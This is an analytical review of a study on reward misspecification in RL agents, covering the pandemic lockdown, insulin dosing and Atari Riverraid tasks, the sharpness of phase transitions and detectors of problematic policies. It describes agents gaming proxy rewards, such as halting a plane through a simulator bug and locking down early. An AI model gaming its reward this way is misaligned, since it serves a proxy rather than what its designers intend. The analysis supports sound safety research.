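The published set of labelled policies contains 13 pandemic policies, six problematic and seven acceptable. It again gives only a rough lower limit for the threshold, because the trusted reference policy has two layers of 16 units.

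The automatic detectors give some evidence about how the behaviour changed. One that averaged a policy's differences from the reference policy over a whole run scored 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while one that used the range of the differences scored 88.1%. The better detector therefore ranked 37 of the 42 possible pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy correctly. As on the ramp, a few decisive moments could explain the gap, such as the first days of an outbreak. But the sample is small, with six problematic and seven acceptable policies, and the scores don't show which days made the difference.

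A change in the kind of behaviour is harder to identify here than in the blocked-ramp case, because a car either merges or stays parked, while a government can lock down one day earlier, then two days earlier, and so on. Pan and colleagues describe one larger and one smaller network and don't report when networks of intermediate size acted. Acting before illness is visible is arguably a different strategy from reacting to it. But even if the timing shifted gradually with network size, true reward could still fall steeply because of how the political cost is defined, for example if it penalises only restrictions imposed while intensive-care use is below a certain level. The plotted drop in true reward is better evidence of a phase transition than the described change in behaviour.

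### Too little weight on health

The second pandemic proxy includes all the costs but underweights health. Pan and colleagues reported no fall in true reward and no phase transition with this proxy.

The likely reason is the one suggested for the acceleration penalty in traffic. In the lockdown example, the early agent does better on both health and restrictions, so a lower weight on health doesn't change which agent scores better. Acting earlier is still better by both the proxy and the designer's own standard, at least until political cost becomes large enough to matter.

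Doing nothing would score best if the weight on health were low enough. Suppose an unrestricted outbreak puts 30 people in critical condition for ten days in a town with 10 hospital beds. Under the original reward, the overflow lowers the score by 0.8 a day, or 8 in total, while the early lockdown lowers it by about 2.2. The weight on health would have to fall from 0.4 to below 0.11 before doing nothing scored better, so a designer could cut it by 70% without changing the agent's choice.

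Even a weight that low might not make true reward drop as networks grow. Never imposing restrictions takes no skill, so even the smallest network could probably learn to do it, and true reward would be poor at every size. So a proxy isn't necessarily safe just because true reward doesn't drop. Here too, the paper doesn't give the reduced weight.

Leaving out political cost is different because acting early lowers the other two costs and raises only this one. Without the political term, only the economic cost in the proxy counts against locking down at the first positive test, and early action reduces that cost in the long run.

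### More random testing

To test observation fidelity, Pan and colleagues raised the share of the population tested at random. If there were ten hidden cases, testing 30% of people without symptoms each day instead of 2% would reveal about three cases a day instead of one every five days. The agent could then respond long before anyone reached a hospital.

More testing tended to lower the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy reward. This is weak evidence that better observations make the problem worse. It is even weaker evidence of a threshold, since a slight decline doesn't suggest one, and Pan and colleagues didn't label the result a phase transition.

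The direction fits the network-size result, because an agent that detects an outbreak sooner can lock down sooner. But, as with finer control in traffic, the proxy reward didn't clearly rise, so this isn't strictly reward hacking.

Extra testing also slows the virus, because from level 1 upwards, people who test positive are asked to stay home. Kompella and colleagues found that testing everyone every day and isolating those who tested positive often ended the outbreak. Part of the change in true reward could therefore come from slower spread rather than from the agent's better information. A cleaner experiment would give the agent more accurate numbers without telling the simulated residents their results.

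### Is early restriction a failure?

The larger network's policy led to less intensive-care use and fewer restrictions on average, so someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer it. It counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward.

They justify the term by arguing that a government that imposes restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke public unrest, and they cite an article on the political economy of the pandemic. The concern is reasonable because governments need public support, and a designer could realistically forget to account for it. The experiment doesn't require everyone to share the goal of limiting political cost. It tests whether a more capable agent will sacrifice that goal when the designer cares about it but the proxy leaves it out, and they report that it does.

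Kompella and colleagues, however, treated an objective close to this flawed proxy as the real one. They trained an agent on a reward with no political term, found that the agent beat their best hand-written policy on every measure they compared, and presented this as a success.

The result also depends on how the political term is written. Suppose the true reward in the lockdown example penalized every day of lockdown with fewer than 20 people infected. The early agent would incur the penalty on all 22 days of its lockdown, and the late agent on about 28 days, because it has to stay in lockdown while a larger outbreak dies down. The late agent would then look worse politically as well. If the true reward instead applied a fixed penalty for starting a lockdown with fewer than 20 people infected, only the early agent would incur it. Both rules are plausible ways to express that people dislike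 restrictions without visible illness, yet they rank the two agents in opposite order.

Research on pandemic politics doesn't settle whether a political cost term should encourage or discourage early restrictions. Acedanski modelled a government that needs political support and found that an election within a few months tends to bring immediate and stricter measures, so early restriction can be politically attractive. When the election is later, delay becomes the better choice. In a model of a political leader's stay-at-home decisions, McAdams and Day (2024) found that behaviour during an epidemic depends on whether people spread the disease mainly before or during sickness. For a virus that spreads before symptoms, as this one does, waiting until illness is visible lets many more people become infected.

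There is also a case for leaving political cost out on purpose. Manta et al. argue that in decisions on vaccines, masks and ventilation, US officials put appeasing a tired public in the short term ahead of long-term welfare. On that view, political pressure distorts policy, and an agent that ignores it might serve people better. A designer could reply that a policy the public won't accept can't do much good, even if it scores well on health.

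The simulator can't test that reply because, in its original settings, residents have a 99% chance of following the rules each hour, no matter how early a lockdown starts or how long it lasts. If unrest made people less willing to comply, an unpopular lockdown would lead to more infections, and the proxy's health term would capture part of the political cost. Instead, the true reward penalizes the larger network for a public reaction that never affects the simulated epidemic.

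## Insulin dosing: health risk in place of treatment cost

The insulin proxy is the only one of the nine for which true reward fell as networks grew but Pan and colleagues marked no phase transition. The agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its proxy reward measures medical risk, while the true reward measures the expected cost of treatment to the patient. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and at the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, their treatment cost more overall.

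### A simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, because their bodies can't produce it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms health over the years, while too much makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycemia), which can quickly lead to coma or death.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, built the environment to develop software for an artificial pancreas, in which a controller reads a glucose sensor and operates an insulin pump. The environment uses a model of glucose in the body that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The model describes the patient's state with 13 numbers and comes with 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults.

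Every five minutes, the agent receives a noisy glucose sensor reading and chooses an insulin dose. Its input covers the past four hours of readings and doses, 48 of each. The input doesn't include meals, which vary in number, size and timing, so the agent has to infer them from the readings. Insulin that arrives soon after a meal limits the rise in glucose with less risk of low glucose later. Fox and colleagues found that their trained agent gave most of its after-meal insulin within an hour, while a standard controller took more than 90 minutes.

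The dose can take any value from zero up to roughly what the patient needs for a normal meal. Fox and colleagues first tried an algorithm that requires a fixed list of doses, but no practical list covered both the small doses needed for most of the day and the large ones needed after meals. They switched to soft actor-critic, which Pan and colleagues also used.

Fox and colleagues' original reward let the agent limit its losses by ending a run early. At each step, the agent received the patient's risk as a negative score, and a run ended if glucose became dangerously low or high. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stays at a risk of 25 forever gives the agent a total penalty of 25/(1 − 0.99) = 2,500 points. If the run ends after ten steps, the total is less than 1,000, even at a risk of 100 per step. Fox and colleagues added an extra penalty of 100,000 points for ending a run this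 way, and in tests on six patients the share of runs with a catastrophic failure fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

### How the proxy scores a glucose reading

Pan and colleagues based the proxy on a risk measure that Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000) introduced in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*. The measure corrects for the asymmetry of the blood glucose scale. The target range for someone with diabetes is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Dangerous lows fall in the narrow band below 70, while highs can reach 600, so an error of 50 mg/dL matters much more on the low side.

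For a glucose reading G in mg/dL, the risk is

r(G) = 10 · f(G)²

with

f(G) = 1.509 · [ (ln G)^1.084 − 5.381 ]

The natural logarithm, ln, compresses the high end of the scale. The constants 1.084 and 5.381 place zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and make both the target range and the full range from 20 to 600 symmetric around it. The factor 1.509 scales the result so that risk runs from 0 to 100. Squaring f makes risk positive for both low and high glucose, and makes large departures from zero count for much more than small ones.

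| Reading | ln G | f(G) | Risk r(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 50 mg/dL | 3.91 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| Normal: 100 mg/dL | 4.61 | −0.22 | 0.5 |
| High: 250 mg/dL | 5.52 | 1.50 | 22.4 |

The two readings carry nearly the same risk, although the low one is about 62 points below the zero-risk level and the high one is about 137 points above it. The risk is just under 8 at both 70 and 180, the edges of the target range.

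Kovatchev and colleagues also averaged the risk from low glucose alone to get an index of how prone a patient is to hypoglycemia. They tested it on 96 adults who measured their own glucose for a month. The index averaged 5.2 in people with a recent history of severe hypoglycemia (episodes that required someone else's help) and 2.0 in the others. The index, that history and the speed at which risk changed together accounted for 46% of the variation in severe episodes over the next six months. That is useful to a doctor, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty in converting glucose readings into an expected number of hospital visits, as the true reward in this task requires.

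The proxy probably penalized high glucose readings as well as low ones, although Pan and colleagues describe it as reflecting the likelihood of a hypoglycemic episode, which seems to cover only low glucose. An agent could minimize the risk of low glucose by withholding insulin, which would keep glucose high, but the larger networks gave more insulin.

The choice of formula may have encouraged this. Fox and colleagues used a different risk function, which treats readings of 70 and 280 as equally risky. Under Kovatchev and colleagues' formula, 280 has a risk of about 29, nearly four times that of 70. An agent trained on it has more to gain from bringing down high readings, which takes insulin.

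The larger networks gave more insulin and still reduced the risk of hypoglycemia, possibly because they timed it better. A network that detects a meal early can give a large dose while glucose is rising. If it responds late, a large dose may cause hypoglycemia and a smaller one leaves glucose high. Pan and colleagues don't report when their networks gave the insulin, so this explanation is a guess.

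### When the safer treatment costs more

The true reward counts two expenses, hospital visits and insulin. Pan and colleagues used average prices of $1,350 for an emergency-room visit for hypoglycemia and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. If h is the expected number of visits and u is the number of units over the same period, then

expected cost = 1,350h + 0.32u

A larger network reduces spending on visits but increases spending on insulin. Avoiding one visit saves as much money as about 4,219 units of insulin cost (1,350/0.32). If the network uses more than that many extra units per avoided visit, its treatment is more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues report that the larger network's treatment was more expensive, but give neither the doses nor the number of visits.

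The virtual patients of Fox and colleagues need a total of 16 to 60 units of insulin a day, so the break-even amount of 4,219 units would last one patient between 70 and 264 days. Kovatchev and colleagues studied adults who took an average of 0.58 units per kilogram of body weight a day. At that rate, a person who weighs 70 kg takes about 41 units a day, and 4,219 units would last 104 days.

A small daily increase in insulin can reach the threshold of 4,219 units because hospital visits are rare for many patients. Suppose a smaller network gives 40 units a day and a larger one gives 44. The extra four units cost $1.28 a day, or $467 a year, and reach the threshold in about 2.9 years. The larger network is cheaper only if it prevents more than one visit in that time.

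In Kovatchev and colleagues' sample, people with a history of severe lows went on to have an average of 4.8 in six months. If one in ten led to an emergency visit, that would be about one visit a year, and preventing little more than a third of those visits would save enough to cover the cost of the larger network's extra insulin. The same two networks could therefore rank differently for different patients. Halving the price of insulin would double the break-even amount to about 8,438 units.

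### Why the decline might be gradual

Pan and colleagues classified the fall in true reward as something other than a phase transition, but their text doesn't describe how much of it occurred at each network size. The most natural reading is that the decline was gradual. This may be because an agent can increase the dose a little at a time and each extra unit adds the same small amount to the cost, but their experiments don't test this explanation.

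In the following invented example, each network gives two units a day more than the next smaller one and prevents slightly more visits.

| Network | Insulin per day | Expected visits per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 36 units | 0.50 | $4,880 |
| Second | 38 units | 0.45 | $5,046 |
| Third | 40 units | 0.41 | $5,226 |
| Fourth | 42 units | 0.38 | $5,419 |
| Largest | 44 units | 0.36 | $5,625 |

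Cost rises by roughly $165 to $210 at every step, so there is no threshold. The behaviour doesn't change in kind either, because all five networks treat the patient the same way and differ only in how much insulin they give.

The traffic agents also chose from a continuous range of accelerations, yet their true reward dropped sharply, so a continuous range of actions can't be the whole explanation. The difference may lie in the effects of small changes in action. A car that brakes a little harder can miss its chance to merge, after which its commute keeps getting longer, whereas an extra unit of insulin costs 32 cents however many units the patient has already had.

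The cost of insulin changes more regularly with dose than the body's response does. The agent makes 288 decisions a day, so cutting each dose by 0.01 units removes nearly three units a day. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two rewards and trained agents on cost. They show a policy that was merely more likely to give slightly less insulin at each step, yet typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A small change in dosing could therefore cause a sudden change in the number of hospital visits. The risk-based proxy offers some protection, because a dose that caused many more episodes of low glucose would also lower the proxy reward.

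Noise could also hide a threshold. Fox and colleagues found that performance fluctuated widely during training. When they tested the final networks, almost half of the ten-day runs ended in catastrophic failure. This fell to 0.07% when they rejected any network that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL and then chose among the rest by their results on separate validation runs. If agents of the same size vary this much, a plot with only a few agents per size could make a sharp drop look gradual.

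### Would a patient choose the cheapest treatment?

Pan and colleagues defend cost as the true reward by pointing out that a patient with little money may choose the treatment with the lowest expected cost over the one with the lowest risk. They cite research on people who use too little insulin because of its price. This underuse is a real problem, but it doesn't show that these people want the cheapest treatment, since many probably want the best health they can afford.

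These two aims can favour different agents. In the example above, the smallest network is best for a patient who wants the lowest cost, and the third is best for one who can spend $5,300 a year and wants the fewest emergency visits. For the second patient, moving from the smallest network to the third is an improvement, even though the true reward falls.

Expected cost also includes only the hospital bill for a severe low. Kovatchev and colleagues note that such episodes can cause accidents, coma and death, and most people would pay something to avoid them even if hospital care were free. If a patient would pay $5,000 on top of the bill to avoid one, the break-even amount rises from 4,219 units to about 19,844. At four extra units a day, the larger network would then be worth choosing if it prevented one visit every 13 years, rather than one every 2.9 years.

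The formula may be incomplete even as a measure of cost. The only hospital price that Pan and colleagues give is for hypoglycemia, but high glucose also leads to complications that are expensive to treat, often many years later. If only visits for hypoglycemia count, the cheapest policy is to give no insulin. The patient would pay nothing for the drug and would never need treatment for hypoglycemia caused by insulin, but would soon be dangerously ill. An agent trained on this "true" reward could do far more harm than one trained on the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reverses these roles, with health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

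*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is inconsistent about the objective of the insulin task. Its summary of the nine proxies gives the objective as minimizing health risk, but its discussion of the results defines the true reward as expected cost. If the summary were right, the larger networks would have done better at the intended task, because they lowered health risk.

The insulin task has the most contestable true reward in the study. The pandemic task also depends on a debatable judgement, but its true reward keeps health and the economy and adds political cost. The insulin task's true reward replaces health risk with treatment cost, so health counts only when it leads to a bill. The result still shows that agents trained to reduce risk will spend more on insulin when the proxy gives them no reason to save money. Whether this is a failure depends on how much the patient values health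 relative to money.

Researchers could ask patients which outcomes they want instead of assuming an answer. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) introduces PAINT, a method that learns a reward from past patient records annotated to reflect those preferences. Scoring the smaller and larger networks on such rewards would show whether the extra insulin made the treatment worse in the patients' view.

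## Atari Riverraid: longer training and larger networks

Riverraid is the only one of the four simulators in which true reward didn't fall for any proxy as networks grew. The study's only test of longer training was also in Riverraid, where true reward did fall.

### The game and its two proxies

Riverraid is a 1982 shooting game in which the player flies a jet up a river, seen from above. The jet crashes if it hits a bank, an enemy or a bridge, or if it runs out of fuel. It can speed up and slow down, but it can't stop or turn back. The player scores points by shooting targets, with 30 for a tanker, 60 for a helicopter and 500 for a bridge. Bridges block the river, so the player has to destroy each one to continue. After a crash, the next jet starts from the last bridge destroyed.

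Pan and colleagues ran the game in OpenAI Gym, a library of standard environments for reinforcement learning. The agent observes raw pixels and picks one of eighteen actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without firing. The traffic agent received the speed of the car in front as an input, but the Atari agent has to learn to find the jet and the river banks in an image. A larger network may therefore improve the agent's perception as well as its flying.

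One proxy gives too little weight to smooth movement. The other rewards the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". For both proxies, they define the true reward differently in their summary of the nine tasks than in their discussion of the results.

| | Smooth movement counts too little | Pacifist run |
|---|---|---|
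| Kind of flaw | Misweighting | Ontological |
| True reward in the summary | Score points while moving smoothly | Score points while moving smoothly |
| True reward in the discussion | Stay alive while moving smoothly | Game score |
| Does it fall as networks grow? | No | No |
| Does it fall with longer training? | Yes | Not reported |

### Why the pacifist proxy did no harm

Larger networks did better with the pacifist proxy, even though it looks like a poor choice because it penalizes the action that earns points. They did worse with average speed, which seems a much more sensible proxy for commute time.

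Pan and colleagues found that agents with more parameters typically manoeuvred more skilfully. They fired less often but survived much longer and gained points by passing checkpoints. In an invented example of how the proxy and true rewards can rise together, the proxy gives one point per frame survived and subtracts ten per shot.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Frames survived | 1,500 | 4,500 |
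| Shots fired | 40 | 10 |
| Proxy reward | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| Bridges destroyed | 2 | 6 |
| Other targets destroyed | 10 tankers, 5 helicopters | None |
| Game score | 1,600 | 3,000 |

The larger network loses 600 points by not shooting tankers and helicopters, but gains 2,000 from the four extra bridges. It still shoots at bridges because it would otherwise crash into them. In this example a bridge appears every 750 frames, so if one shot destroys it, the agent gains by firing unless the penalty exceeds about 750 points per shot. With a larger penalty, the agent would do better to crash at the first bridge, and the proxy might look less harmless. The paper doesn't give the penalty it used.

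A flawed proxy doesn't necessarily become more harmful as agents improve. In Riverraid, both the proxy and the game score reward skilful flying, and the larger networks got better at flying. In the merge task, by contrast, a larger network could get the most proxy reward by learning to park on the ramp.

The agents may still have scored much lower because they trained on the proxy. If the larger network in the example had also destroyed 40 tankers and 20 helicopters, it would have scored 5,400 instead of 3,000. Comparing network sizes doesn't measure this loss, because every agent trained with the same penalty on shooting. To measure it, researchers would have to train agents of the same sizes on the game score.

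### The plane that stayed at the start

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports that some agents found another way to survive, using a simulator bug to stop the plane at the start of a level. The simulation keeps running, so the agent collects reward for staying alive without dodging or shooting anything. It presumably scores few points or none, because a stopped plane can't reach a bridge.

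Surviving longer means getting further up the river only while the jet has to keep moving. The bug lets the jet stand still, so an agent can survive without making any progress. An agent trained on the game score would have had no reason to stop the jet, so the failure required both the bug and the flawed proxy.

These agents fit the usual description of reward hacking, with a high proxy reward and (almost certainly) a low game score. Yet the study's summary lists "no" for a fall in true reward with this proxy. Both can be correct if the "no" describes the trend across network sizes rather than every agent, but then a "no" doesn't guarantee that all the agents behaved well. Pan and colleagues also don't say whether their plot of true reward against network size includes the halted planes.

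The paper reports only that "some of the agents" exploited the bug, so it is unclear whether finding it took a more capable agent or just a lucky one. The paper doesn't report how many agents exploited it, how large their networks were, how long they had trained or which actions halt the plane.

How easily an agent could find the bug depends on which actions trigger it. If triggering it requires leaving the controls alone for the first ten steps, an untrained agent that picks randomly among the eighteen actions would do this about once in 3.6 trillion attempts (18¹⁰), so it would almost never find the bug by luck. But if each step of waiting keeps the plane still for one more step, waiting once delays the crash by a step and earns slightly more reward, so training could gradually extend the wait. Even a small network could learn this, since halting the plane would take far less skill than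 flying it.

A large network might be less likely to end up halted. If it learns to fly well early in training, it already earns a good reward and may have less to gain from halting than a small network that keeps crashing. This is speculation, but it's a reason not to assume that an exploit becomes more common as agents become more capable.

Repeated training runs would help separate capability from chance. If researchers trained ten agents at each network size, and the number that halted the plane rose from none at the smallest size to nine at the largest, capability would be the likely explanation. If three in ten did so at every size, that would point to chance. Training only one agent per size is much less informative, because if two of ten agents found the bug purely by luck, there would still be a 22% chance that both were among the five largest.

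### The same agent, trained for longer

To test the effect of training time, Pan and colleagues used the proxy that underweights smooth movement. They describe the true reward as staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated at first, but further training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

The study reports step counts and scores only in a plot, and its text doesn't state when the true reward peaked or how far it fell. The study also doesn't describe a change in the agent's behaviour or call this decline a phase transition.

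A likely explanation is that the agent first learns ways to stay alive that incur small penalties and later has to rely on ways that incur larger ones. In an invented example, each frame survived earns one point. The true reward subtracts five points for each abrupt movement, while the proxy subtracts one.

| Stage of training | Frames survived | Abrupt movements | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
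| Early | 500 | 40 | 460 | 300 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Late | 1,900 | 250 | 1,650 | 650 |

Between the early and middle stages, the agent gains about 17 frames for each additional abrupt movement, which raises both rewards. Between the middle and late stages, it gains fewer than three. This still raises the proxy reward, which increases when the agent gains more than one frame per movement, but it lowers the true reward, which increases only when the gain is more than five. The true reward can therefore fall without the agent discovering a new strategy, if the agent keeps adding abrupt movements after the gain from each drops below five frames.

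Someone who watched only the proxy reward in this example would see steady progress throughout. If they also measured the true reward occasionally, they could stop near the middle stage and keep most of the benefit.

The wider evidence on correlation fits this pattern. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were less strongly correlated in trained policies than in very early ones, although the correlation was still high. They compared fixed policies, so they did not directly measure how the two rewards change as training continues.

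This test comes closest to the common picture of reward hacking starting partway through training. But it is a small test, because the paper describes "an agent" in one game and doesn't mention repeating the run with other seeds. The abstract of the study's 2021 workshop version lists network size, action resolution and observation noise as measures of capability, but not training time.

#### Two tensions in the paper

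The training result seems to conflict with the summary, which lists no fall in true reward for the same proxy. But the summary's column on phase transitions refers to network size, and the "no" on true reward probably does too, in which case both results can be right. Larger networks might avoid obstacles with fewer abrupt movements, for example by reacting earlier, while longer training makes any one network fly more roughly. It's also possible that every network, whatever its size, had passed its peak true reward by the end of training.

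We shouldn't treat network size and training time as interchangeable measures of capability. Pan and colleagues added the other tests partly because a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, and presented them as checks on the robustness of the network-size results. For this proxy, longer training gave a different result from larger networks. A developer who had tested only larger networks would have concluded that the proxy was safe and might then have trained one for too long.

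The second tension is in the definition of the true reward. In the summary, the aim is to score points while moving smoothly, but in the description of the training test, survival replaces points. The difference may be small in ordinary play, where a plane that survives longer also passes more bridges. But a halted plane, which stays alive and never moves abruptly, would be close to perfect under the second definition and useless under the first, because it wouldn't be scoring points.

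If the proxy and the true reward contained the same terms with different weights, as misweighting implies, the bug probably did not cause the fall in true reward during training. Halting the plane would have raised both rewards if both rewarded survival. If they rewarded points instead, halting would have earned nothing on either, and the agent would have had little reason to do it. The bug could explain the fall only if the proxy rewarded survival while the true reward counted points, which would be a bigger flaw than a wrong weight.

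### Earlier failures in Atari games

Researchers had seen Atari agents exploit flawed rewards before 2022. In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on a learned reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate the agent's behaviour. According to Pan and colleagues, agents trained against a frozen version of this model eventually reached a high predicted score but a low actual score in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A frozen model no longer learns from new human feedback, so people can't correct its mistakes once the agent starts to exploit them.

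The word "eventually" suggests that the failure came with longer training, as it did in the Riverraid test. Training time is the only kind of capability that varies in this account, so the account is evidence that continued training on a fixed proxy can do harm, but not that a larger network would do worse than a smaller one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives an older example with a learned reward. The agent learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point. Keeping a rally going takes some skill, so a very weak agent probably couldn't have done it. But again, Pan and colleagues' summary describes a single behaviour, not how it changed with capability.

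Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) briefly mention a different kind of failure in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* In Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, the agent repeated a loop that gave a small reward each time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* doesn't compare weaker and stronger agents in these games either.

These loops may be a sign of too little capability rather than too much. Pan and colleagues call them sub-optimal, which suggests the agent could have earned more reward by playing on. A more capable agent might have found that larger reward and left the loop.

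Whether a better agent would leave the loop also depends on the discount factor. Suppose a loop gives one point every ten steps, while leaving it earns a single bonus of 100 points after 300 steps. The loop earns only 30 points over those 300 steps. But with a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 9.5 points at the start, and the bonus only about 4.9. Even an agent that optimized this objective perfectly would stay in the loop.

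## How well the sharp drops are established

Across the four simulators, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as networks grew, and Pan and colleagues marked phase transitions on four of those five. Comparing small and large networks is enough to show a fall, but showing that it was sharp requires many networks near the threshold and repeated training at each size. The original paper reports little evidence of that kind. Later reruns of three of the tasks provide some, and the evidence for a sharp switch is clearest for the blocked ramp.

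| Simulator | Proxy reward | Flaw | Did true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration is too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes is too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
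| Pandemic | Political cost is missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving with few shots replaces game score | Ontological | No | No |

True reward fell for three of the four ontological proxies but only one of the four misweighted ones. Eight proxies are too few to tell whether using a wrong weight is safer than using a wrong quantity. If the four falls had been distributed at random among the eight proxies, at least three would have been among the ontological ones 24% of the time.

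All four transitions come from the two simulators in which agents were trained with PPO, so the sharpness may come partly from the algorithm. But six of the nine proxies are in those simulators, and four transitions assigned to proxies at random would all fall among those six 12% of the time, so this pattern could also be chance.

Pan and colleagues also define the true reward column of their summary table in two ways. In the caption, they define it as whether true reward drops, but in the main text, as whether the proxy leads to a policy with low true reward. A proxy that produces poor policies at every network size would get a "no" under the caption's definition and a "yes" under the main text's.

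### Why only network size has marked transitions

| What the researchers varied | Where they tested it | Proxy reward | True reward | Marked transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All nine proxies | Rose where true reward fell sharply | Fell for five proxies | 4 |
| Training steps | Riverraid, one proxy | Rose | Rose, then fell | 0 |
| Action resolution | Traffic | Stayed roughly constant | Fell | 0 |
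| Observation fidelity | Pandemic, one proxy | No clear change | Fell slightly | 0 |

The absence of transitions for the other three measures is weak evidence that they never cause sharp drops, because each was tested only once, while network size was tested nine times. If each of those three tests had the same 4-in-9 chance of showing a transition as the network size tests, there would still be a 17% chance that none of them showed one.

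Pan and colleagues also don't report looking for thresholds in the other three tests. Those tests support the general claim about capability, but the evidence for sharp drops comes only from the test of network size.

### Networks, seeds and thresholds

Pan and colleagues don't report how many networks are in each plot of reward against network size or how many seeds they trained at each size, and they report no statistical test. They also give no rule for placing the lines that mark the transitions, so they probably placed the lines by eye.

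A seed is one repetition of training, not one run of a finished policy. For the labelled policies, the researchers averaged true reward over 5 runs in traffic and 32 in the pandemic. This reduces the noise in scoring a policy to about 45% of its single-run level in traffic and 18% in the pandemic. It does not reduce the random variation in training, which can lead two networks of the same size to different strategies.

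An invented example shows why that luck matters. Five networks of increasing size learn either to merge or to block the ramp, and their chances of blocking are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The risk rises steadily, so no size is a threshold. But a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch, with every network up to some size merging and every larger one blocking. With ten seeds per size, roughly one, three, five, seven and nine networks would block, and the gradual rise would be obvious.

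The difference matters for safety testing. If the risk rises gradually, a developer can find the exploit early by training several small agents and looking for one that exploits the proxy reward. If there is a true threshold, small agents won't reveal the exploit, however many the developer trains.

A plot also can't resolve a drop more finely than the spacing between its networks. If ten networks cover a ten-thousandfold range of parameter counts, with the same ratio between neighbours, each is about 2.8 times as large as the one before, so a decline that takes a doubling in size could look instantaneous.

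The appendix plots show proxy reward on the left-hand axis and true reward on the right-hand axis, so how steep one curve looks beside the other depends partly on how the researchers scaled the axes.

A better test would fit both a smooth curve and a single step to the results, then check which one predicts new training runs more accurately. It would have to account for the choice of where to put the step. With ten networks, the step could go in any of nine places, and the largest gap between neighbouring networks will often look like a break even when the underlying decline is smooth.

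### What the labelled policies add

The published set contains 74 labelled policies of varying network size, in five groups. This gives a rough idea of how many networks the researchers trained.

| Group | Policies | Problematic | Best F-1 score | F-1 score from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge network, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge network, speed near the merge | 16 | 9 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
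| Merge network, average speed | 23 | 7 | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck network, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 13 | 6 | 0.923 | 0.632 |

The F-1 score measures how well a detector picks out problematic policies, combining the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. The table shows the best result from the three detectors that Pan and colleagues compare in their main results. The last column, calculated from the counts, shows the score for a detector that flags every policy.

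The best detector does no better than flagging all ten policies in the misweighted merge group, and only slightly better in the misweighted bottleneck group. A high score would have been useful evidence that behaviour changed where the paper doesn't describe what the cars did. But each group has only three acceptable policies, so we can't learn much from the scores.

That gap in the evidence affects half the transitions. The paper states that it will describe how behaviour changes at three of the four transitions. It then describes one task from each of the four simulators, but only two of these, the blocked ramp and the early lockdown, are marked as transitions.

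#### Labels that widen the gap

The researcher who labelled the policies left out the ambiguous ones. This is reasonable for testing detectors, which need clear examples, but it makes the set unsuitable for judging how sharp a drop is, because removing the middle of a smooth decline creates a gap.

Suppose nine policies have true rewards of 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. If a researcher labels the top three acceptable and the bottom three problematic, and leaves out the middle three as ambiguous, the published rewards are 12, 11, 10, 6, 5 and 4. The largest gap between neighbouring rewards grows from 1 to 4, although the policies have not changed.

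The labels could still show whether problems are related to network size. If problems were unrelated to size, the seven problematic average-speed policies would be the seven largest of the 23 only about once in 245,000 random arrangements. For the ten misweighted merge policies, the equivalent figure is once in 120. But the paper's summary of the set gives the network size of only the trusted policy in each group.

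#### Seven problematic policies under a "harmless" proxy

As the section on traffic explained, the misweighted merge group probably belongs to the acceleration proxy, which Pan and colleagues list as harmless. The group's seven problematic policies could be scattered across network sizes, but that fits poorly with how the researchers chose trusted policies. They picked small or medium-sized networks, reasoning that these earn reasonable true reward without reward hacking. Their choice for this group has two layers of 96 units, the largest trusted policy in any of the five groups. If the proxy does harm at larger sizes, the count of falls should be six, not five. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether it does.

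### Three tasks, rerun with five seeds

Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents on the average-speed, pandemic and insulin tasks, with five seeds for each setting. They kept the network size fixed in each task and varied how far the agent could depart from a base policy. The agent maximizes

J(π, proxy reward) − λ · D(π, base policy)

Here D measures how much the policy π differs from the base policy, and λ is the regularization coefficient. With a smaller λ, the agent can depart further from ordinary behaviour to pursue the proxy.

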